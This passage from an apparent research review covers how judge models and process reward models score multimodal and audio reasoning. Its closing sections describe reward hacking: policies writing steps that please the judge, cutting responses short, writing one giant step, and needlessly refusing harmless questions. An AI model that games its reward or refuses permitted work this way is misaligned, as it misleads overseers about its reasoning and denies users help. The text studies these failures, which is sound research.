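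On the first task, Gemini 3 Pro was told that there was an error, and on the second it got no credit for detecting an error but mislabeling it. Its top score therefore doesn't mean that it overlooked a third of the errors. The set also contains no flawless chains, so it can't measure false alarms.

Knowing the answer to a question helps a model diagnose an error in someone else's attempt, but it isn't always enough. GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% of the questions correctly in a sample where it had named the error correctly. In a sample where it had not, it still answered 71.5% correctly, so it could solve most of those problems even though it had failed to diagnose the error.

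All five models in one comparison gained more from being told the kind of error in a flawed reasoning chain than from being told its location. A process reward model gives the policy at most the location of an error. On 200 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% correctly when given only the flawed chain, 84.0% when also told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when told the kind of error instead. The 6.5-point difference between the last two results is only 13 questions.

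A larger limitation of MMErroR as a test of judges is that every chain ends in a wrong answer, so a judge can detect that something is wrong by solving the question itself. A judge that does this could score well and still miss bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### A planted error behind a right answer

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, removed this shortcut in one part of their benchmark, M-JudgeBench. They chose questions that several models answered correctly, then had a language model insert one small error into a correct solution without changing the final answer. The judge sees both versions and picks the better one. Because both final answers are right, the judge has to assess the reasoning, which makes the test more direct than best-of-N selection or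 MMErroR. For the well question, the judge would compare the sound derivation with a copy in which one line puts the splash at six seconds and the chosen range stays the same.

There are 738 such pairs. The published percentages imply that 248 have a perception error, 238 a logic error and 252 an incidental mistake, such as a misspelling, two swapped digits or a missing phrase. Random guessing would be right half the time. The last column of the table comes from a different part of the benchmark, where the same model wrote both solutions and only one solution has the right answer.

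| Judge | Perception error (%) | Logic error (%) | Incidental mistake (%) | One right and one wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 73.6 |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 61.4 |
| GLM-4.5V, no thinking | 93.2 | 96.6 | 68.3 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 96.8 | 97.5 | 82.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 97.1 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 95.4 | 76.6 | 57.7 |
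| UnifiedReward (trained as a judge) | 83.5 | 87.4 | 77.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 58.4 | 41.3 | 46.0 |

Judges miss perception errors slightly more often than logic errors. On average, they caught 85.4% of perception errors and 88.4% of logic errors. Of the 20 judges tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and the specialized judge R1-Reward didn't show this pattern. The two kinds of error appear in different pairs, so the planted logic errors may have been easier to see.

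Incidental mistakes were the hardest for most judges. This matters more when the mistake is a swapped digit, which can ruin a calculation, than when it is a misspelling. Thinking before the verdict made a large difference here, raising GLM-4.5V's score from 68% to 99%.

### Why planted errors are easier to catch

A judge that catches 97% of planted errors may catch a smaller share of the errors in ordinary reasoning. In the planted-error test, the judge is told that one version is worse, and it can locate the error by comparing two nearly identical versions. A judge that scores chains during training usually gets neither form of help, because it would see only one chain, such as the one with the six-second splash.

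Planted errors can also contradict the text around them. One published example concerns a family tree that shows who has an inherited disease. The clean solution describes person 4 as an affected daughter. The spoiled version changes "daughter" to "son" in one line, but a later step still relies on person 4 being female. A judge could find this perception error without the image. Such contradictions are probably common, because the instructions for planting errors specify minimal changes and an unchanged answer. The true gap between perception and logic could therefore be wider than three points.

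The categories also don't always match the errors placed in them. In another example, the text labeled a logic error consists of doubtful remarks about how a mitochondrion looks in the picture and the false statement that chloroplasts have three membranes. The remarks are closer to a perception error, and the statement is a mistake about biology.

The last column of the table suggests how much these features help. When one model wrote both solutions and only one was right, GPT-5's score fell from about 97% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 74%, even though the judges could use the answer as a clue. These errors arose naturally, but the drop isn't due only to the kind of error. The questions were also harder, since the models that wrote the solutions sometimes got them wrong.

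Training Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary preference data raised its score on planted perception errors from 90.3% to 95.2%, but left its score on the natural pairs almost unchanged, at 57.1%. Adding 13,000 pairs of reasoning chains of varying length and correctness raised the score on natural pairs to 64.7%.

Judges did worst when a wrong answer came with reasoning and the correct answer did not. Chen and colleagues paired a bare correct answer with a wrong but well-structured chain of reasoning, using questions that every model they sampled had failed. They told the judges to put correctness first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer only 23% of the time and GPT-4o only 4%. The judges probably could not solve most of these questions themselves, so they relied on the reasoning they were given.

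That is a bad sign for the well chain, whose two errors fit together into a coherent explanation. The judge has no error-free version to compare it with, and a judge that can't time the splash can rely only on the explanation.

### Whether 0.8 means 80%

Many methods use the size of a judge's score as well as its verdict, so it matters whether the scores are calibrated. For a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels, a score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of continuations from that step reach the right answer.

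*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* compares judges' scores for partial solutions with how often those solutions succeed when continued. InternVL3-8B continued 1,000 partial solutions from each of four image benchmarks, 16 times each. Expected calibration error, one of the paper's measures, sorts the scores into ten bands and averages the gap between score and success rate, weighting each band by the number of scores in it. For a standard process reward model, the average gap was 0.26, and on MathVision it was 0.32.

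Nearly all of the error was overconfidence. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and success rate, was 0.209, and scores that were too high accounted for 0.195 of it. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the continuations instead, the standard judge's Brier score was 0.249, about the same as 0.25, the worst possible result for a judge that gives every step 0.5.

The paper traces the error to two causes by splitting it into two terms:

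score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success rate of the model that produced the judge's training labels, and q₂ is the success rate of the model being scored. The first term is the judge's own error, which grows on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The second term is present even if the judge learned its labels perfectly. If a strong model finishes a solution from some step 80% of the time and a weaker one 50% of the time, a judge trained on the strong model's labels will overrate that step for the weaker model by 0.3.

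BayesianPRM tackles both terms with 20 small scoring heads on one shared model. A further network learns, from a fifth of the data that the heads never saw, which heads to trust for a given step. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores:

w_m ∝ v_m × exp(−r_m / 0.05)

where r_m is the score from head m and v_m is the trust placed in it. If two equally trusted heads give 0.82 and 0.78, the result is 0.79, close to their average. If they give 0.9 and 0.7, the result is 0.70, so strong disagreement makes the judge take the pessimistic view. This lowered the average calibration error from 0.26 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. The scores were still usually too high.

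Better calibration helped less with choosing among answers. With 16 solutions per question from InternVL3-8B, average accuracy over the four benchmarks was 54.3% with a majority vote, 55.0% with the standard judge and 56.5% with BayesianPRM. Selection depends only on which solution ranks highest, so a judge that overrates every solution by the same amount chooses as well as a calibrated one. Calibration should matter more when a decision depends on the score's actual value, such as when to stop sampling.

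Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address that decision with a judge that reports how sure it is. They point out that standard training treats 8 successes out of 16 as an exact success rate, though it is only an estimate. Their judge, BetaPRM, predicts a whole distribution for the success rate, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ. Its standard deviation is

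σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Two steps can both have a mean of 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.20 when κ = 3 and 0.04 when κ = 99. Training rewards the judge for assigning high probability to the observed count, so it heavily penalizes predictions that are confident and wrong.

With this judge, a system can generate solutions in batches and stop once the low estimate of the top solution's score is above the high estimate for every other solution. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in another strong solution and continues from there. This method was more accurate than always generating 16 solutions and used up to 33.6% fewer tokens. In ordinary best-of-16 selection, BetaPRM beat a standard judge by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. The 3.4-point average includes a 4.3-point gain on MathVision, which is probably 13 questions, judging by the percentages.

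The two papers differ on how trustworthy BetaPRM's scores are. In the BayesianPRM experiments, BetaPRM was slightly worse calibrated than the standard judge, with an average error of 0.29, but it still chose slightly better answers. A judge's estimate of its own certainty is also a prediction, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar questions.

All of these calibration figures compare scores with how often continuations succeed, not with human labels. If a policy writes down the echo formula for the well but still picks the correct answer, 200–300 m, in 12 of 16 continuations, a perfectly calibrated judge would give the formula 0.75.

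## How reliable the judges are on audio

The best-documented judge of audio reasoning comes from the Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge. Its organizers wanted to rank systems by their reasoning as well as their answers, so they built a scoring method called MMAR-Rubrics and tested it against other models and people.

### Five criteria and a zero

MMAR-Rubrics starts from human-written reasoning for each of the 1,000 questions in MMAR, whereas He and colleagues used machine-written references for Audio-DeepThinker. Gemini-2.5-Pro turns the human reasoning for each question into five criteria. GPT-4o then reads a system's reasoning, marks each criterion as met or not met, and gives a brief reason. The score is the share of criteria met, so it ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If the final answer is wrong, the score is zero.

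GPT-4o works from text, so it can check claims about the recording only against the criteria. It can also score too generously. It gave the well chain 0.4 for meeting two criteria, but one of them requires a chain to use the speed of sound correctly to calculate how long the sound took to travel up the well, and this chain never calculates that time. Strict marking would have given it 0.2.

Ma and colleagues added the zero rule so that systems would get no credit for hallucinated reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion. But the rule gives the same zero to a chain that times the splash correctly and makes one later slip as to a chain that invents everything. It also mixes accuracy with reasoning quality:

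rubric score = (share of answers that are right) × (average share of criteria met when the answer is right)

A system that answers 80% of questions correctly and meets 60% of the criteria on those questions scores 48%. A system that answers 60% correctly and meets 80% of the criteria gets the same score, although its reasoning is much better on the questions it gets right.

*Audio-Cogito* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by dividing the rubric score by accuracy to get a Correct Reasoning Score. This score doesn't measure the chains that led to wrong answers, and it has a high floor. Mellow, a model with only 167 million parameters, answered 30.0% of the MMAR questions correctly, barely more than the 29.3% expected from random guessing. Most of its right answers were therefore probably luck, but its Correct Reasoning Score was 0.61. Presumably, almost any chain that reaches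 the right answer can easily meet some of the criteria.

Scoring the chains behind wrong answers has risks too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA-Rubrics, which does not automatically give these chains zero. It averages six automatic measures, such as how closely the sounds named in a chain match the recording. In one example, the task is to identify the region a pronunciation of "bottle of water" comes from. The answer is India, but Qwen2.5-Omni identified the speech as standard English without a regional accent and chose the United States. Its chain scored 0.84 for substance and a perfect 1 for how well each step follows from the last. The paper attributes the error to a gap in the model's knowledge of Indian English. But the chain makes a false perceptual claim when it says there is no regional accent, so a score of zero would have been more accurate in this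 case.

### Agreement between models

To find out whether the scores depend on which model does the marking, Ma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much the raters differ on the same chain, and D_e is how much they would differ if their scores were shuffled among the chains. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

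GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini scored 664 chains by one model, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking. All of the chains had right answers, a sensible restriction because the zero rule would have made the raters agree automatically on chains with wrong answers. Alpha was 0.79 with the five criteria, meaning that the raters disagreed 21% as much as expected by chance. It was slightly lower, at 0.75, with a simpler method in which the raters compared each chain with the human-written one and gave it a single score on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o scored the chains five times, alpha was 0.92 with the criteria and 0.91 with the scale.

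The three rater models can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they all used the same criteria and worked without the recording. If the human-written chain had put the splash at six seconds, the criterion would have required six, and all three might have marked down a chain that correctly put it at eight. Alpha would then be high even though the marks were wrong. The raters may also all score detailed, fluent text too highly, which would raise their agreement without making the scores more accurate.

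### Fifty pairs ranked by people

The challenge organizers also had people choose the better chain in each of 50 pairs. The chains came from Qwen3-Omni-Thinking and the top three single models in the competition. The organizers then checked which chain in each pair GPT-4o scored higher.

| Scoring method | Same choice as people | Opposite choice | Tie | Correct among decided pairs | Correct among all pairs |
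|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five criteria | 17 | 2 | 31 | 17 of 19 (89%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| One five-point scale | 15 | 8 | 27 | 15 of 23 (65%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

When the criteria favored one chain, people preferred the same chain 89% of the time, but with only 19 decided pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 97%. The five-point scale did less well. It got 15 of 23 pairs right, and a coin toss would do at least that well about one time in ten. The main benefit of the criteria was fewer reversals, with two compared to eight for the scale.

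But 62% of the pairs tied on the criteria, although people had found a difference. Ties are likely when a score has only six possible values and good systems meet most of the criteria. In training, two tied chains would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from the difference people saw.

The zero rule complicates both interpretations. If only one chain in a pair had a right answer, the criteria would almost always favor that chain, and people probably would too. Such a pair tests the answer check more than the judgment of reasoning. If both answers were wrong, the chains would tie at zero. Ma and colleagues don't report how many pairs were of either kind. A cleaner test would use only pairs in which both answers are right.

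People also rated chains from nine models on a five-point scale after hearing the recordings. Their scores had a correlation of 0.67 with those from ARIA-Rubrics, higher than with any of the six measures alone. Li, Sun and colleagues give the size of this test as 450 chains in one place and 90 in another. Most of their p-values fit a sample of about 18, the number of combinations of nine models and two benchmarks, so the correlation probably compares averages for whole models. Training requires comparisons between single chains from the same model, and a method that ranks models well can still be unreliable on single chains.

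### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

In the final of the challenge, 14 single models and 16 agents, which combine several models and tools, answered all 1,000 questions. This table shows some of the results, with the rubric score divided by accuracy in the last column.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Rubric score (%) | Score per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ranked 1st | 76.9 | 69.83 | 0.91 |
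| Agent ranked 2nd | 77.4 | 66.23 | 0.86 |
| Agent ranked 9th | 77.1 | 60.25 | 0.78 |
| Single model ranked 1st | 74.0 | 65.29 | 0.88 |
| Single model ranked 11th | 62.5 | 47.49 | 0.76 |
| Single model ranked 12th | 62.6 | 38.93 | 0.62 |

The agents ranked first and ninth got 769 and 771 questions right, but their rubric scores differ by 9.6 points. The standard error of that difference is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

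The cause of the gap is less clear. The winning agent could use more than 40 audio tools, and it queried the recording again when its confidence was low. Its chains may have met more criteria because it gathered better evidence, or because it wrote more of its evidence down. The ninth agent may have reasoned worse or just more briefly.

Ma and colleagues conclude that agents reason more soundly than single models. The top agent beat the top single model by 4.5 points, but about 2.6 of those points come from its higher accuracy. The second-ranked agent scored slightly lower per right answer than each of the top three single models. The agent described in *Audio-Mind* (2026) had a rubric score of 66.5%, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni, but some of that gap could also come from more right answers.

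### Grading answers is a different task

Judges agree closely with people when they grade the content of an audio model's answers. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) tested this on spoken conversations in *Audio MultiChallenge*. People wrote 1,712 yes-or-no criteria for the model's last reply, such as whether it avoids mentioning leather products. Six text models and human graders marked replies against the criteria. The models' agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for o4-mini.

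Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, calibrated Qwen3-8B as a judge of answers to questions about spoken passages. It received a transcript, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and agreed with human grades on 88 of 93 answers (95%). In a separate comparison, removing the transcript lowered agreement from 94% to 90%, even though the grading instructions never mentioned the transcript. Having the judge work through a rubric step by step lowered agreement to 88% and took 14 times as long.

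Some of the disagreements were not due to judge errors. In one case, the reference answer listed only one of two properties named in the recording, so the judge marked complete answers as wrong. A mistake in a human-written reasoning chain could make MMAR-Rubrics scores wrong in the same way.

These figures don't show that judges can assess reasoning about audio. In both studies, the judge graded a reply or an answer against human-written text, which usually told it all it needed to know about the recording. A reasoning chain can contain many claims about the recording that no reference mentions. To grade one, the judge also has to decide whether each inference follows, which neither study tested.

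### Labels for individual steps

People labeled every step of VisualProcessBench from scratch, but as of early December 2026, no audio benchmark appears to have been labeled this way. The closest is AudioProcessBench (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which contains 23,497 steps from 3,872 reasoning chains by six models. Two models that process audio, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, first labeled each step as correct or as one of six kinds of error. Where the models disagreed, two people reviewed the chain and a third settled any dispute.

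Where the models agreed on everything, two reviewers checked only a random sample of 200 chains. The reviewers agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' labels are reliable. But this figure measures agreement between the reviewers, and it would be more useful to know how often they agreed with the models.

About 41% of the steps were wrong, and roughly three quarters of the errors were about what the recording contains. The researchers gave eleven models the recording and the chain and had them score each step. The next table gives the balanced accuracy of the three best models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors of a given kind that the judge caught and the share of correct steps that it accepted. Guessing would give 50%.

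| Kind of error | Share of errors (%) | Gemini-3-Flash (%) | Step-Audio-R1 (%) | Qwen3-Omni-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or speaker wrongly reported as present or absent | 32.3 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| Wrong pitch, emotion, instrument or similar quality | 26.8 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 66.2 |
| Conclusion that the audio evidence doesn't support | 15.0 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Misheard or misunderstood words | 11.8 | 73.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
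| Faulty inference from correct observations | 8.6 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Wrong timing, order or duration | 5.4 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

Timing errors, like the false delay in the well chain, were among the hardest to catch. They were also the rarest, at 526 steps, so these figures are the least certain. One of Gemini's timing figures may also be wrong, because its main score of 72.1 is higher than the average of the same two rates. The paper's main score for each kind of error is the harmonic mean of those rates, which can't exceed their average.

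Gemini-3-Flash came first overall, with 67.9 points against 37.2 for random scoring. The score averages three kinds of test, including answer selection, so it isn't the percentage of errors Gemini caught. Gemini may have had an advantage because a model from the same family helped write the labels.

How well a model answered questions only roughly predicted how well it judged. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered fairly well but judged worse than the 3-billion-parameter version. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Gemma-4-E4B's overall score from 38.1 to 50.5. Most of the stronger judges were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning chains than in those of other models. This weakness could affect methods such as Fan and colleagues' AudioRSI, in which the policy supervises its own reasoning.

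The judges' step scores helped somewhat in choosing answers. When Gemini picked the chain with the highest total score, 59.4% of the chosen answers were right, compared with 47.5% for random scores. But totals favor long chains, since ten steps at 0.6 beat five steps at 0.9. An average might have worked better.

### No trained step judge for audio

All eleven judges were general models following a prompt. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an audio counterpart to VisualPRM, which would be a reward model trained on step labels for audio reasoning. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a reward model that can process audio, but that model was trained on preferences between responses. In AudioRubrics, Yu and colleagues use a judge that takes the recording as input, but they combine its verdicts into one reward per response.

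*When Scaling Fails* (Mao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a step-level reward for audio. Its policy breaks a question into sub-questions, and a text model, Qwen3-32B, scores the reasoning on each one. The text model receives the question, the correct answer and a caption, but not the recording. The paper combines the scores with a geometric mean, which one bad step lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63. The geometric mean makes up 70% of the reward for reasoning, and a score for the whole chain makes up the rest.

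## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge

A judge that makes many mistakes can still help choose among finished answers. In best-of-8 selection, the policy stays the same, so the judge scores only the kinds of responses the policy already writes, and each mistake affects only one choice. But in training, every update makes highly scored responses more common, including those the judge overrates.

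Suppose a policy uses a stock phrase in 1% of its responses, and the judge scores these responses 0.82 and equally good ones without the phrase 0.80. In best-of-8 selection, the phrase turns up in about 8% of groups and does little harm. In GRPO with groups of eight, a single response with the phrase gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a 0.02 difference in score can produce advantages this large. Over many updates, the phrase could spread to almost every response, raising the average reward without improving the reasoning.

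A model trained to please the judge can raise its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common form in multimodal models, in which the model guesses from language patterns instead of using the image. A text-only judge would do little to discourage this.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometry example. Three neighboring angles are in the ratio 2:3:4, and the lines that bisect the two outer angles are 84° apart. In its first three steps, a model trained on step scores stated the ratio, mentioned the bisectors and wrote that it would set up an equation. It then took two ninths of 84° and answered 18.66° for the smallest angle. But the 84° includes only half of each outer angle. If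 the angles are 2x, 3x and 4x, then x + 3x + 2x = 84°, so x is 14° and the smallest angle is 28°. The first three steps contain almost nothing a judge could mark wrong, so the average score can stay high even though the solution fails.

More generally, scoring a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing, because the model may learn to write what scores well without changing how it reaches its answers.

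### Labels from wrong answers and altered images

The geometry example comes from the URSA project, in which Luo and colleagues tested the same judge both for choosing answers and for training. The policy, URSA-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics questions with images. They built the judge, URSA-8B-RM, from URSA-8B and trained it on step labels from two sources.

For the first source, the researchers collected about 553,000 wrong solutions by URSA-8B and looked for the first bad step in each. As with VisualPRM, a step passes if at least one sampled continuation from it reaches the right answer. To save computation, they started at the middle step. If any of 16 continuations from it succeeded, they searched the later half of the solution, and otherwise the earlier half. A 12-step solution then takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 12. They also added about 180,000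 solutions with right answers and labeled every step in them correct, a rule that would mark every step in the well chain correct too.

The second source, with about 302,000 solutions, trains the judge to detect misread images. Gemini 1.5 Flash took a correct solution, changed one detail that came from the image, and continued from the false detail. In one example, the graph of a cubic function passes through (−3, −8), but the altered solution gives the point as (−3, −7). The algebra that follows is correct for the false point but leads to the wrong function. The altered step and all later ones count as incorrect.

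The next table shows accuracy in percent when different methods choose among eight answers by URSA-8B. The MathVista figures cover only its geometry questions.

| Method | MathVerse | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 45.7 | 81.7 | 28.7 |
| Majority vote | 50.1 | 83.9 | 31.9 |
| Judge trained without altered images | 52.6 | 83.8 | 30.5 |
| Judge trained without continuation labels | 51.4 | 83.1 | 29.8 |
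| Judge trained on both | 54.2 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

With only one kind of label, the judge did worse than a majority vote on two of the three benchmarks, but with both kinds it beat the vote on all three. The continuation labels contributed more, but there were also more than twice as many solutions with those labels.

### Two simple rewards that failed

Luo and colleagues then tried two ways of adding this judge's scores to GRPO. One version adds the average step score to the outcome reward:

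R = o + mean(p)

Here o is the outcome reward and p₁ to p_n are the step scores. The other version gives each step its own advantage. It normalizes outcome rewards and average step scores separately, as *CORA* does with its two rewards, and multiplies the part from the judge by the step's score:

A_t = p_t × (normalized average step score) + (normalized outcome reward)

Both versions were less accurate than plain GRPO on 500 held-out questions. Responses also became shorter, with fewer steps. The researchers conclude that the policy quickly learned to write steps the judge would approve, which don't necessarily lead to the right answer.

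Another problem could explain some of the step-by-step version's failure. When a response's average step score is below the group's, the normalized average is negative, so the formula penalizes the highest-scoring steps most. If the normalized average is −1, a step that scored 0.9 gets −0.9 from the judge's part of the formula, while a step that scored 0.1 gets −0.1.

### Why the responses got shorter

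The researchers attribute the shorter responses to length bias, a tendency for a judge's scores to depend on a solution's length, regardless of its quality. This bias comes from the training labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, few continuations reach the right answer, so its later steps get bad labels. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions by a text-only model and found that the first error came, on average, 34% of the way through the reasoning. If URSA's wrong solutions are similar, about two thirds of their steps have bad labels.

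The last step is correct only in solutions with right answers, about one in six of the judge's training examples. A judge can therefore fit its training data fairly well by giving lower scores towards the end of every solution, without checking whether any step is correct.

A policy rewarded for its average step score gains by stopping early if later steps would score lower. For example, three steps that score 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89 average 0.92. Adding two sound and necessary steps that score 0.80 and 0.75 would lower the average to 0.86. In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues say the resulting policy tends to describe the image and then reason only briefly.

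Other rewards favor long responses, which is why AudioRubrics has a length penalty. Adding up step scores also favors length. *Stop Summation* (2025), a study of text-only models, identifies such sums as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Its method, PURE, gives each step credit for the lowest score from that point on, so extra high-scoring steps don't increase the credit. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the first step gets 0.1, whereas a plain sum would give it 1.9.

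Even with PURE, a policy can exploit the way its text is divided into steps. *Logs of PURE*, the project's training notes, describes a run in which the baseline favored answers with fewer steps, and the model began writing each answer as one extremely long step.

### Penalizing a sudden drop

Luo and colleagues looked for something in the judge's scores that stayed reliable during training. The judge remained good at choosing among answers, and a sharp fall in its scores within a solution remained a useful sign of a wrong answer. They therefore stopped using the scores themselves as a reward and used only these falls. Their method, Process-Supervised GRPO (PS-GRPO), finds the largest relative drop between neighboring steps:

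δ = the largest value of (p_j − p_{j+1}) / p_j

The reward for the whole response is then

R = 1 if the answer is right and δ < 0.3

R = 0.5 if the answer is right and δ ≥ 0.3

R = 0 if the answer is wrong

The paper gives the judge's scores for two solutions to a question about a circle and its tangents:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
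| Right answer | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Wrong answer | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

In the correct solution, the largest drop in score is 10%, from 0.98 to 0.88, so the solution earns the full reward of 1. In the other solution, the score falls by 49% at step 4, which misapplies a theorem about angles in a circle. That solution earns nothing because its answer is wrong. If it had reached the right answer anyway, it would have earned 0.5.

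Suppose an audio judge of the same kind scored the four responses to the well question and detected the false delay. The valid derivation would earn 1, the lucky guess 0.5, and the two wrong answers 0. The advantages would be +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. With only an outcome reward, the lucky guess had an advantage of +1, the same as the derivation, so PS-GRPO still encourages the guess, but much less. If the judge accepted the delay and the echo formula, there would be no drop, and the guess would earn the full reward.

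The rule doesn't penalize a gradual decline in scores, which makes it less sensitive to length bias. Scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.58 bring no penalty because they never fall by more than 16% in one step. But a chain that scores 0.3 at every step also avoids the penalty, even though the judge rates all of it as poor. Penalizing a correct answer by mistake can also do harm, especially when the other answers in the group are correct and earn the full reward.

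### What PS-GRPO added

The researchers trained URSA-8B on about 15,000 questions, with eight responses to each. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 58.2%. The paper reports a relative improvement of 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO on the same data. The 3.1% figure implies that plain GRPO reached about 56.4%, so the judge added roughly two percentage points.

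The gain depends on the settings. In this table, the penalty is the amount subtracted from the reward for a right answer when there is a drop, and the threshold is the smallest drop that triggers the penalty.

| Penalty | Threshold | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 57.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 57.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 57.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 55.8 |

(The paper prints 56.3 in the last row, but that row's six benchmark scores average 55.8.) Changing the threshold by 0.1 in either direction removes about half the gain from the judge. With a penalty of 1, a right answer with a drop gets no more reward than a wrong one, and the advantage over plain GRPO disappears. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so 58.2% is probably a little high.

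Using the same judge to select answers, without training the policy, worked at least as well. When the judge chose the best of four answers from the original URSA-8B, average accuracy over the six benchmarks was 58.3%, and with eight answers it was 59.6%. Selection takes several times as much computation for each question, while PS-GRPO needs the judge only during training. Developers could also combine the two, but the paper doesn't report how well the judge selects among the trained model's answers on these benchmarks.

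The paper also doesn't measure whether the reasoning improved. Luo and colleagues give examples of the lucky guesses that PS-GRPO should discourage. One response includes the line "Let me guess that the perimeter of DBE is equal to AB" and still gives the correct perimeter for the triangle. They don't report how common such responses were before and after training.

### Measuring what a flawed reward encourages

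Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking with deliberately imperfect rewards. Their rewards score complete responses, not reasoning chains, and most are simple rules. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. After a first round of training on reference responses, the researchers used GRPO with one of three rewards:

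- The decision reward depends only on whether the response refuses or answers, and on whether the question is risky. The paper calls it "outcome-only", but it doesn't check whether the answer is right.
- The reference reward also gives credit for using words from a reference response.
- The image-word reward adds credit for mentioning items on a list of what the image shows. It also penalizes words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response.

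The decision reward favors refusing when the policy can't tell whether a question is risky. The correct choice between answering and refusing earns 3 points on a risky question and 1.5 on a harmless one, and the wrong choice loses the same amount. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of risk is above one third.

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, then judged which responses were reward hacking. Its instructions covered faults such as needless refusals and generic answers that ignored the image. The table gives the percentage of responses it classified as reward hacking.

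| Policy size | Decision reward | Reference reward | Image-word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

With the decision reward, the smallest model's reward kept rising during training while the quality of its responses fell. After GRPO, the larger model rated them 0.98 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The 32-billion-parameter policy hacked the reward less, but 54.9% of its responses were worse than before. With the reference reward, average quality rose at every size, although between 26% and 42% of responses got worse.

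Yao and colleagues also conclude that training creates new failures, because in several settings hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen. This measure doesn't show whether the earlier response to the same question was already a failure, so the falling quality ratings are better evidence of harm.

Adding the image words made hacking slightly more common at every size. The researchers suggest that a policy can earn this credit by naming objects without using them in its answer. Each difference is small, about 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, so the main evidence is that all four are increases.

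For a different task, answering questions about charts, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge. It received the image during training and judged whether the response's main claims fitted it. Hacking fell from 10.0% with the reference reward to 8.5% with this judge. The same model also did the final evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that particular model. Because the task also changed, the study can't isolate the difference between matching words and judging the image. A fairer comparison would use both methods on the same questions and have people evaluate the responses.

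Chart questions also gave the clearest example of a reward rising much more than accuracy. When the reward depended only on the response's format, it rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

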